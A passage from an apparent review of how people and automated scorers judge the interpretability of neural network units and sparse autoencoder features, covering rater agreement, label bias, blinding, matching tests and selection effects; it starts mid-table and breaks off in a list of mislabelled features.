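| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
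| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six raters gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but they agreed on little else. The third person gave almost every MACO set the lowest possible score, while the first found MACO nearly as clear as EnergyDPS. The human averages in the paper's main results, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, match the scores of the first three people only. Including the fourth person's scores changes the averages to 2.02 and 1.79, which reverses the order. The study does not report kappa, and averages cannot show whether two raters found the same features clear.

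Zhou and colleagues used CLIP to turn each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar lists. They then measured how spread out the lists were for each set of pictures, giving more weight to descriptions with higher clarity scores. The raters' descriptions were most alike for EnergyDPS, with a spread of 0.2505, compared with 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2917 for MACO.

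This design can detect when everyone sees a clear theme but each person names a different one, which a yes-or-no question would miss. The study gives no figure for descriptions of unrelated pictures, though, so it is hard to tell whether a spread of 0.25 is close to consensus or to no agreement at all. People scored EnergyDPS about a point higher than DiffExplainer for clarity, but the spread of descriptions was only about 5% smaller.

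### Raters can agree and be wrong about the network

Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently a procedure gives the same result. Validity is whether the procedure measures what it is supposed to measure. Poor reliability limits validity, but good reliability does not guarantee it.

Suppose a channel responds to folds in pale fabric. The image collection includes many wedding photographs, so the nine images that activate the channel most strongly all show brides. Five raters all label them "weddings" because they grew up in places where brides wear white. Five raters from a place where brides wear red might agree just as firmly on "white dresses". The same channel also responds to curtains and tablecloths, but neither group was shown images of those.

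The raters would give the same answers if the nine photographs came from a wedding photographer's website and no network had been involved. Their agreement rules out the possibility that one rater imagined the theme, but having more raters look at the same nine photographs adds no information about how the channel responds to other images.

Shared habits of looking can have the same effect as shared culture. People tend to notice faces and large objects in the foreground, so if a channel responds to the grass behind a row of dogs, most raters will probably write "dogs". *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) provides some evidence of such habits. It asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Participants' agreement with each other was fairly low (kappa of at most 0.40), and their choices agreed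 most with a simple rule based on what stands out visually.

AI raters may not solve this problem, because they learned to describe pictures largely from captions that people wrote and probably picked up many of the same habits. Agreement between a person and GPT-5.4 is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two observers whose mistakes are unrelated.

Realistic pictures can also encourage agreement. The image generator in EnergyDPS was trained on natural photographs, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour plausible-looking explanations and miss evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural.

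### When low agreement counts against an interpretation

Very low agreement can still be informative. If a researcher says that a unit detects dog heads, and five people who look at the images that activate it most strongly write five unrelated things, the interpretation is doubtful. Their disagreement is a good argument against claim 1, that people see a common theme in the examples. If the researcher's only evidence was that the theme is obvious from the pictures, the stronger claims lose their support too.

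Low agreement is weaker evidence against the idea that the unit does something orderly, because it can have other causes. Kappa may be low only because nearly every unit in the sample looked coherent. The raters may also have been careless. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that crowdworkers gave wrong answers about 13% of the time even for concepts as simple as "lizard". Or the theme may be real but unfamiliar to the raters. Dalvi and colleagues allow for this when they call a cluster without a visible theme "uninterpretable" and note that BERT may learn relations between words that people cannot grasp.

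Specialist subjects test the argument most clearly. Suppose a feature in a language model responds most strongly to *haloperidol*, *methadone*, *erythromycin* and *ondansetron*. A lay rater may see four unfamiliar words, or recognize one or two and write "medicines". Haloperidol treats psychosis, methadone is an opioid, erythromycin is an antibiotic and ondansetron prevents nausea, but a pharmacist would probably notice that all four can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way. Disagreement among lay raters would be a poor reason to reject the heart-rhythm interpretation. Even if they all agreed on "medicines", it would still make sense to look for a narrower interpretation. The crowdworkers in Hoyle and colleagues' study faced a similar problem when they gave low ratings to a topic made up of abbreviations from company earnings reports.

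People who know the subject can accurately predict when specialist features will activate. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of sparse autoencoder features from a system that searches medical texts, and judged whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages. In the other three, the feature activated when the experts thought it would not.

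This result does not show how much the experts' training helped, because no lay group did the same task. The 30 features also came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so they were probably among the easiest to describe. A better test would give lay raters and specialists the same mixture of everyday and technical features. If lay raters agreed only on the everyday features while specialists agreed on both kinds, the lay raters' disagreement would reflect their lack of specialist knowledge. If the specialists also disagreed about the technical features, that would be evidence against the proposed interpretations of those features.

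## How labels, instructions and layout influence ratings

Raters may also agree because the study gives them the answer. They may see the proposed label before they rate, or they may know which method made the pictures and expect it to do well. The layout can also reveal the answer, for instance if the highlighted word is in the middle of a passage only when the right answer is yes. In each case, a high score may be due to the study's design rather than the unit.

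### Three tasks with less and less help

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested a new kind of feature visualization with 58 volunteers. The method adjusts a synthetic image to make its activations in several layers similar in distribution to those of real photographs, rather than to maximize a unit's activation. For an output neuron, the photographs come from the class it stands for, and for an inner neuron, they are the image crops that activate it most strongly.

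The volunteers did three tasks in a fixed order:

1. They read the name of a class and scored, from 1 to 5, how well each method's picture reflected it. They did this for ten classes.
2. They saw the crops that most strongly activated an inner neuron and scored how well each method's pictures matched them. They did this for ten neurons.
3. They saw nine pictures with no name or reference image and described each one in a word or short phrase. A text encoder then measured how close each description was to the hidden class name.

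VITAL did best on all three tasks. In the first two, it received roughly ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, its median similarity between description and class name was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. At the 5th percentile, VITAL's similarity was close to 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

Görgün and colleagues describe the first task as typical of such studies but say it has "the largest implicit bias", because the class name reveals what the picture should show. A volunteer who reads "espresso" can search a brown smear for a cup instead of having to recognize the cup unaided. The third task therefore provides the best evidence that people can read VITAL's pictures. But it needs a correct answer to compare the descriptions with, and inner neurons don't have one.

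Asking raters in the second task how well the pictures resembled the reference crops favours VITAL, because VITAL builds its pictures to produce activations like those of such crops. MACO, the only other method in this task, does not. The instructions also asked for a single score covering both how well the pictures reflected the reference images and how interpretable they were. A low score could mean that a picture was clear but did not match, or that it was hard to make out.

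The tasks used different pictures and different measures, so comparing them does not reliably show how much the class name helped. The volunteers had also seen ten named pictures before they described any. VITAL led in every task, so the name probably did not determine which method scored highest, but it may have raised every method's scores.

### What a label does to the person who reads it

Experiments on ambiguous pictures isolate the effect of a label better. Samaha, Boutonnet and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*, used Mooney images, which are pictures reduced to black and white blotches. For 15 of the harder images, crowdworkers without help named the object correctly 11% of the time. A second group, who were also shown a category such as "musical instrument", were correct 40% of the time. A third group chose from 15 names and were correct 52% of the time,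 compared with about 7% expected from guessing. The groups were separate samples, not randomly assigned. The researchers had also picked images that few people could name, so scores might have risen a little even without help.

Two further experiments did assign people at random. Some students learned what the images showed ("Please look for CAKE"), while others saw the same images about as often without names. Everyone then judged whether two images were physically identical. Students who knew the names were faster in the first experiment and more accurate in the second, where the images appeared only briefly. The task never asked what the object was, so a wish to agree with the label probably doesn't explain the result. The names seem to have changed how well the students saw the images. A sound can have a similar effect. According to the review *Changing What You See by Changing What You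 Know*, hearing a young woman's voice helps people find the young woman in an ambiguous drawing.

In these experiments the label was true, because the picture contained a cake. Nobody knows in advance whether a neuron's label is right, and a wrong label may also help people find something that fits it. This could partly explain why random words scored higher than expected in Oikarinen and Weng's study.

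In perhaps the most common crowd test of neuron labels, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), raters see a label alongside the inputs that most activate the neuron. The paper points out that this test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the label. If a neuron responds to dog heads, "dog heads" and "animals" both get perfect scores, because raters never see the cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive. A rater who is shown "animals" also has little reason to look for a narrower theme.

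Suggestions change people's answers about ordinary text as well. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers on each excerpt chose 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had picked. When workers saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Workers with suggestions felt more confident, but they did no better on questions that checked their understanding.

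Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' answers to grade GPT-4. Its average F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.47 against the unassisted answers and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Validating an automatic neuron label by showing it to people and asking whether they agree could raise the label's score in the same way.

Suggestions can also make raters more consistent. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), people who saw an example score before rating a chatbot's answers gave scores closer to it and were generally more consistent than people who saw none. A high kappa is therefore weaker evidence of a real theme if every rater read the same label first. A shared label may also lead all raters to miss the same things. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), one team of experts listed topics unaided, while another started from 22 topics that a language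 model had found. The model's list left out five topics that the unaided team considered important.

### Explanations that belong to something else

If the mere presence of a label raises ratings, a label from the wrong unit should raise them too. Studies of placebo explanations have run a similar test with explanations of single predictions. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large a model's error was. All saw the input data and numerical measures of each input's influence. Some were also given a written explanation of the case, and others were given one that a language model had written for a different case.

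| Written explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this case | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different case | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. Real explanations clearly raised participants' confidence compared with no explanation, while the increase for swapped explanations was borderline (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ reliably between real and swapped explanations. Participants evidently gained some confidence from the text without becoming more accurate.

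Other results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews a study in which placebos raised trust only when people thought a human had written them. It also reports that people learning from chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they could act on than after placebos. An explanation's content can matter, but people's satisfaction or confidence may not show whether it did.

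Even an accurate explanation can lead people to believe more than it supports. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people accurate explanations of two simple models. Participants judged one statement that the explanation supported and another about something it left open. For example, one kind of explanation gives the smallest change to an application that would reverse a decision. A reader might wrongly assume that this also shows which part of the application mattered most.

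People most often read too much into the explanations they understood best. Those who did so were more confident than those who recognized an explanation's limits. "Dog heads" is a very easy explanation to understand, so raters may readily assume that the network uses the neuron to recognize dogs.

### Hiding the method from the rater

Researchers who compare their own method with an older one have a reason to favor their own, even if they try to be fair. Blinding keeps them from doing so by hiding which method produced each result. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, used blinding to compare standard sparse autoencoders with a "gated" version, which separates the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how active they are.

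Five expert raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order, without knowing which autoencoder, layer or part of the model each came from. They were given no labels, so for each feature they decided for themselves whether its behaviour had an explanation, wrote it down if they found one, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

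Raters were not fully blinded. Because of a debugging problem, they judged the features from Gemma's attention layers separately, so they knew which part of the model those features came from. They still did not know whether a feature was gated or standard, which matters most for the comparison.

The analysis paired each gated feature with a standard one that had the same rater, layer and part of the model, so a rater's generosity could not favour either type. With "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.060). Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that gated features were at least comparable to standard ones, but not that they were better. In a later blinded study, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters also found three types of sparse autoencoder similarly interpretable.

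By contrast, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers rated their own features, inspecting 30 from each autoencoder together. They warn that they may have been overconfident about features that are actually polysemantic. Because they worked together, they produced no independent ratings to compare.

Raters can sometimes recognize a method even when its name is removed. MACO's pictures often contain distinctive fine-grained noise, so anyone familiar with these methods could probably have picked them out in Zhou and colleagues' blinded study. Two autoencoders trained on the same language model are easier to disguise, since raters see the same kind of text for both.

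*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) addressed this problem by randomizing both the question and the order of the outputs. Researchers changed a model's activations to push its output towards a concept, and reviewers compared the result with the unchanged output. About half the time, reviewers were asked which output showed the intended concept, and otherwise they were asked which showed the opposite concept. A reviewer who could spot the altered output and always chose it would have been right only about half the time.

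### Cues in the layout

Tests scored by a language model can have the same kind of problem. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined tests stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes data about language model features. In these tests, a language model reads an explanation of a feature, then reads short snippets with some tokens (words or parts of words) marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

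For the small language model GPT-2, the snippets that activate a feature are 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token. The software marks the most active tokens, which almost always include the ninth. In snippets that do not activate the feature, it marks tokens chosen by a random number generator, but it resets the generator each time, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the ninth token.

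Chen tried a rule that ignores both the explanation and the words and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating snippets) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the explanations and 0.5 for guessing. A rule based on counting the marks scored 0.969, but it required knowing how many marks the non-activating snippets carried. It worked because non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks on average and activating ones had 1.9.

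This study tested machine scorers, with no human raters, and does not show that the scorers relied on these cues. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked, but for Llama 3.1 70B the difference was under 4 points and could have been due to chance. When Chen placed the marks so that they no longer revealed the answer, both rules fell to chance accuracy and Llama's accuracy hardly changed. Chen concludes that the level of a score on this data is weak evidence about the explanation, but does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong.

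People could plausibly learn such a pattern too. A crowdworker who judges fifty snippets may notice that the middle word is highlighted whenever "yes" seems right, especially if the task gives feedback. In a matching test, the kind of object in each image can also reveal the answer.

To address the position cue, Chen cut the text at random points. A separate check used shuffled explanations as a control. On the new snippets, predictions from Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when Jev was given the right explanation, and 0.013 when it was given one from another feature. Jev's predictions therefore depended on the content of the explanation.

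### An experiment on neuron ratings

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to rate neurons with or without the proposed label. Researchers could choose 100 units at random and show two groups the same nine images for each. One group would see the images alone, and the other would read the proposed label first. Both would rate from 1 to 5 how strongly the images share a theme before describing the theme in their own words. Nobody would know which method had produced a unit or its label.

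Some sets should contain nine unrelated images and a label borrowed from a real unit. Suppose labels raise the average rating of the real sets from 3.2 to 3.9. If the sets of unrelated images also gain 0.7, the labels have probably just made raters more generous. If those sets' ratings hardly change, the labels have more likely helped raters notice something that the real images have in common. Swapping the labels of some real units would test whether the label has to be the right one.

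The descriptions from the group without labels would help show whether people see the proposed theme unprompted. If the proposed label is "dog heads" and most of these raters write "dogs" or "dog faces", they have found nearly the same theme on their own. If they write "grass" or "brown things", a high rating from the other group reflects the label more than the images.

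## Tests that ask raters to pick the matching image

Raters who score coherence or write descriptions can see a theme that has little to do with the unit. In a matching test, a rater studies examples for a unit and then picks which of two new images also activates it. The unit's activations determine the right answer, so the result depends on the network as well as the rater.

### How a trial works

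Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed the version that most later studies follow:

1. The researchers run 50,000 photographs through an image classifier and rank them by how strongly they activate one channel.
2. The participant sees nine reference images from the top of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the bottom on the other.
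3. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle. One comes from near the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom.
4. The participant picks the query that they think also activates the channel strongly, and says how confident they are on a scale from 1 to 3.
5. The screen shows the right answer, and the next trial moves on to a different channel.

Lay participants received a simpler explanation, which called the strongly activating images a computer program's "favorite images." Some conditions used feature visualizations instead of reference photographs, but the query images were always photographs.

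A person who guesses is right half the time. If people either know the answer or guess, the correction that kappa uses for chance agreement also gives the share of trials in which they knew:

share known = (score − baseline) ÷ (100 − baseline)

With a 50% baseline, a score of 92% means that people knew the answer in 84% of trials, and a score of 75% means that they knew it in half.

Suppose the nine strong references show a zebra, a deckchair, a barcode and other striped things. A high coherence rating would show that people see stripes in those nine pictures, which is claim 1. In the matching test, the rater must use the stripes to choose between two new pictures, such as a picket fence and a bowl of soup. If the stripes were a coincidence, the strong query would be striped no more often than the weak one, and raters would be right about half the time. A score well above 50% is therefore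 evidence for claim 2, that the theme predicts which new inputs activate the unit strongly.

The score doesn't show what the theme is, because raters never write it down. One rater may be thinking of stripes and another of things made of wood, and both will pick a picture of a fence. A high score means the references helped people pick the matching image, but it doesn't confirm any particular label.

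### Experts, lay people and hand-picked channels

Borowski and colleagues tested channels of InceptionV1. In their first experiment, ten people who were familiar with image networks did 45 trials in each of three conditions. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, 82% with feature visualizations, and close to 50% with no references. The last figure suggests that the two query images did not give the answer away by themselves.

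The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with them. Photographs have a built-in advantage, since the correct query is another photograph from the same end of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of references. With nine strong and nine weak references, people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with visualizations. With one strong reference and no weak ones, they scored 73% and 64%. The 72% for visualizations was ten points lower than in the first experiment, which had different people and mostly different channels, so a single figure such as 82% is weak evidence.

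Ten of the 23 participants were experts on image networks and 13 were lay people. Borowski and colleagues had expected the experts to do better, but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). A study this small could easily miss a modest difference. The result is still plausible, because matching photographs of animals and household objects requires no knowledge of neural networks. It provides little evidence about medical scans or drug names, where the relevant expertise is knowledge of the subject.

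The first experiment also tested whether the attractive examples in publications are typical. It compared 36 random channels with nine that researchers had picked because they looked easy to interpret. People did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not significant for photographs (p = 0.59) or for visualizations (p = 0.18). It was significant when the two were pooled (p = 0.035), so hand-picking probably helps a little. The size of the effect is hard to judge because people were already so accurate with photographs that they had little room to improve, and because all nine hand-picked channels came from just one of the four branches in InceptionV1's layers, whereas the random ones came from all four.

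Visualizations can carry information about a unit even when people do not find them intuitive. Before the main trials, participants saw visualizations for three hand-picked channels next to photographs that strongly activate those channels, and rated the visualizations from −100 (not intuitive) to +100 (intuitive). The ratings varied widely and averaged close to neutral. Yet participants who were given visualizations of this kind in the main trials answered far more accurately than chance.

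Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and that they could not explain how the participants had done it. A few participants said that if one query image clearly resembled the weakly activating reference images, they picked the other.

### Nine networks and less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the test on Mechanical Turk to find out whether units become easier to interpret as networks and their training sets grow. They compared nine image networks. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), has 6.8 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest has 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs and others on 400 million.

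More than 1,900 workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 passed the quality checks. Each worker did 40 trials, plus five with obvious answers mixed in to catch anyone not paying attention. About 30 people saw each unit.

With photographs as references, raters picked the matching image roughly 80% of the time for all nine networks, though the networks' classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs appeared slightly harder. Photographs also helped raters more than visualizations did in every network for which the researchers compared them.

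The queries in these trials were as extreme as possible. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with the same references but with queries from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Only one image in a hundred activates a unit more strongly than an image at the 99th percentile. Even so, scores with photographs fell steeply at this first step, and scores with visualizations fell to near 50%. A unit's score in the easy version was also a poor predictor of how far that score would fall.

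The harder version would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its peak and to something else at lower levels, because the references would then illustrate the wrong thing. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of very strong activations. This makes an abrupt change at the top less likely but does not rule it out, because the distribution shows only how many images fall at each level, not what they depict. If the content does change, a theme taken from the top nine images describes the unit poorly anyway.

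The matching test therefore supports claim 2 mainly for images that activate the unit very strongly or very weakly. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, the strong query was always among the 110 most activating of 50,000 photographs, and the weak query was among the 20 least activating. A score of 92% measures how well people separate those two groups. Supporting claim 3, that the theme describes the unit over all inputs, requires tests that also sample the images in between.

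### Solving a trial by category

People can also pass the test without knowing what a unit responds to. In the 2026 version of their study, Colin and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to fish scales. The photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least may show dogs. If the queries are a fish and a dog, a rater can sort them by kind of animal without noticing the scales, and would do just as well if the neuron responded to fins. In one of the study's trials, it was easier to tell that the unit was unrelated to monkeys than to see what it did respond to.

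Colin and colleagues call this a semantic confound. They tried to remove it by choosing weak references from the same categories as the strong ones. For each set of strong references, they searched the 400 least activating images for nine with matching ImageNet labels. When they found too few, they moved up WordNet, a database that arranges words from specific to general, and accepted images that shared a broader category. They matched every unit within four such steps except one, which they dropped.

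After looking through the resulting trials, they judged that the control had only partly worked. Broad matches may be one reason. The WordNet category four steps above "tabby cat" is "carnivore", which also includes dogs.

The three experiments were mainly meant to compare neurons with directions in activation space. In total, 481 people gave 16,835 responses, and each person saw either neurons or directions. The researchers started with 80 neurons in each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and the older VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and split the layer's activations on those photographs into ten directions using non-negative matrix factorization, which rewrites activations as sums of a few components with no negative amounts. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten.

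| Network and weak references | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no category control | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In ResNet50, the directions' advantage grew from 4.7 points to 8.9 after the categories were matched. It should have shrunk if category shortcuts had produced it. The growth is uncertain, because different people took part in the two experiments and each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, but the advantage clearly survived the control. It may not extend to directions learned from a layer's activations on a whole dataset, a question Colin and colleagues leave to future work.

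ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher than VGG16 when people were shown directions (p = 0.016), but the two classifiers did not differ significantly when people were shown neurons. Colin and colleagues attribute this to superposition. The directions they found in ResNet50 were spread over more neurons than those in VGG16, so a test of single neurons probably underestimates ResNet50's interpretability.

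### How far elimination alone can go

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strong references with nearly useless ones, photographs ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, and kept the weak references. If the test measured only how well people understand what activates a unit, scores should have dropped to 50%.

People still scored above chance, with 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Vision transformers are a newer kind of network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them together. Borowski and colleagues could not have detected this effect with their no-reference trials, because those trials also removed the weak references.

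The difference between the two baselines can change how networks rank. In Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 data, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline and get 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baselines, however. With baselines of 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, the formula for the share known gives 57.5% and 56.9%, which is nearly a tie. A three-point difference in raw scores is too small to rank two networks whose baselines differ by more than six points.

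### Right answers from the wrong theme

Even with perfectly matched categories, a rater could pick the right image every time with the wrong theme in mind, because many things occur together in photographs. Suppose a channel responds to thin lines that spread out from a central point, and the photographs that activate it most strongly all show bicycles with spoked wheels. A rater who thinks "bicycles" will pick the same query as a rater who thinks "spokes", and both will score 100%.

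To tell the two themes apart, a researcher needs queries that fit only one of them, such as a bicycle with solid wheels and a Ferris wheel. Queries from the two ends of the ranking seldom provide such a pair, because the strong query usually has both properties and the weak query has neither. Covering the spokes in an image of a bicycle can also separate the themes, since the rest of the bicycle stays visible. Researchers have asked people to predict how such changes affect a unit.

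A perfect score would also leave claim 4, that the unit affects the output, untested. In their comparison of neurons and directions, Colin and colleagues used separate estimates of how sensitive the classifier's answer was to each unit. Directions and neurons had about the same influence in ResNet50, and directions had slightly more in VGG16. These estimates are some evidence for claim 4, but they don't come from the participants' answers.

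### Asking where a feature is and what it is

Colin and colleagues removed the second query for the main experiments in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, so that participants could not answer by elimination. Participants saw a feature visualization, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of the regions responsible for the activation. In one task, they clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in writing and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

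The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The units were sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on category labels. The other four were foundation models, which are networks trained for general use. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone. ViT-S is smaller than the other five.

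The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. A click on a spot with average activation scored 50, and a click on the strongest spot scored 100. They also measured how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were, on a scale where identical descriptions scored 1.

| Network | Location of clicks | Similarity of descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
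| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the label-trained network of about the same size, for both clicks and descriptions. Networks that performed better on standard vision tasks did not tend to score higher. Networks whose features activated in small, compact regions did score higher, but six networks are too few to tell whether compactness was the cause.

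DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings but the lowest scores on the other two measures, so a study that collected only confidence ratings would have ranked it first.

A rater might also score above 50 on clicks without understanding the feature, by always clicking on the main object. The researchers chose features that mattered most to the network's answer about a photograph, which probably lie on the main object more often than on the background. Scoring a simple rule that clicks on the most prominent object would show how much this habit contributes.

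### Replacing the raters with a similarity score

Human matching tests are expensive, and Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated them with DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each query, the method takes the average similarity to the strong references and subtracts the average similarity to the weak ones. If *D*₁ is the result for the right query and *D*₂ the result for the wrong one, then:

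probability of a right answer = σ(α × (*D*₁ − *D*₂))

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when the two queries fit the references equally well. The constant α controls how quickly the probability rises, and the researchers set it using 5% of the units that people had already judged. A unit's score is its average probability over 20 trials.

Across the units in the 2023 dataset, the automated scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80. Because only about 30 people had judged each unit, chance variation would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. When scores were averaged over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98.

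Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the method on units that nobody had judged. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 units with the highest automated scores and the 42 with the lowest, and tested 236 new participants on them. Participants did best on the high-scoring units, worse on random units, and worst on the low-scoring units.

The researchers could then score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Using human participants for this would have cost over a billion dollars. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (correlation −0.54).

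These checks show that the automated score predicts how people would do in the matching test. They do not show that a high-scoring unit has one meaning or that the network uses it. They also weaken the case for reading much into the human scores. DreamSim compares pictures without access to the network or a description of the unit, yet its results match people's almost as closely as the noise allows. A high human score may often mean only that the strong images look more like one another than like the weak ones. Even for a ResNet-50 before any training, the automated score was above chance, apparently because many of its units respond to colour.

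Simple automated comparisons can reproduce some of the patterns in the human data. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran an automated matching test on a small-image classifier using three rules. One compared the images' average colours, another used a measure of perceptual similarity, and the third checked only whether the images shared a category label. With all three, accuracy fell as the queries became less extreme, and directions that the researchers had found by clustering did better than neurons. A person's success on such trials could therefore reflect colour or category as easily as a more specific theme. Klindt and colleagues also found that the perceptual rule predicted people's actual choices reasonably well only in the early layers of a ResNet50.

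Zimmermann and colleagues, by contrast, used their automated score in a first exploratory test and found no systematic difference between sparse autoencoder features and the original units. Whether directions do better than neurons may depend on how researchers find the directions.

Automated scores also differ in which human task they replace. The similarity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, which researchers checked against people's comparisons of image sets, replaces a coherence rating rather than a prediction of how a unit responds to a new image.

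Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated a prediction task instead. A language model reads captions for patches of five images and a feature's activation on each patch, then writes an explanation. A language model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on patches of other images, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. They checked this score in a user study and compared it with established measures, including the similarity score. The established measures did not correlate with the new score or with one another, so a vision feature that does well on one of them may do poorly on another.

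## Selected units and selected inputs

Researchers writing an interpretability paper choose which of a network's many units to show and which few inputs represent each one. If they show only the clearest units, readers will overestimate how many units have a clear theme. Readers may also misunderstand a unit, even one picked at random, if they see only the inputs that activate it most strongly.

Selecting units can mislead readers badly because networks have so many of them. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and 50 of them have a clear theme. A paper that shows ten of those 50 will look convincing, and everything in it may be true, but the other 95% of the layer has no clear theme. Hand-picking made little difference in Borowski and colleagues' matching test, though participants did well on almost every channel. Sparse autoencoders leave more room for selection to mislead, since a single layer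 can have tens of thousands of features.

### Coffee, coffins and climate change

In 2024, Anthropic presented sparse autoencoder features from its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The company also steered the model, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation to change the model's output. The model normally answered "Walk" when asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. It answered "Walk across the bridge" when the company held a "transit infrastructure" feature at five times its maximum activation.

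In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how well such demonstrations generalize. They had no access to Claude's activations, so they used Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with public weights, along with already published autoencoders that had about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. A language model had written the features' labels.

The researchers first looked for a feature as good as the published ones and found one labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and activated more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When they raised its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

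Other features did not match their labels:

- One labelled "references to coffee" responds to the letters "coff", so it also activates on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket".
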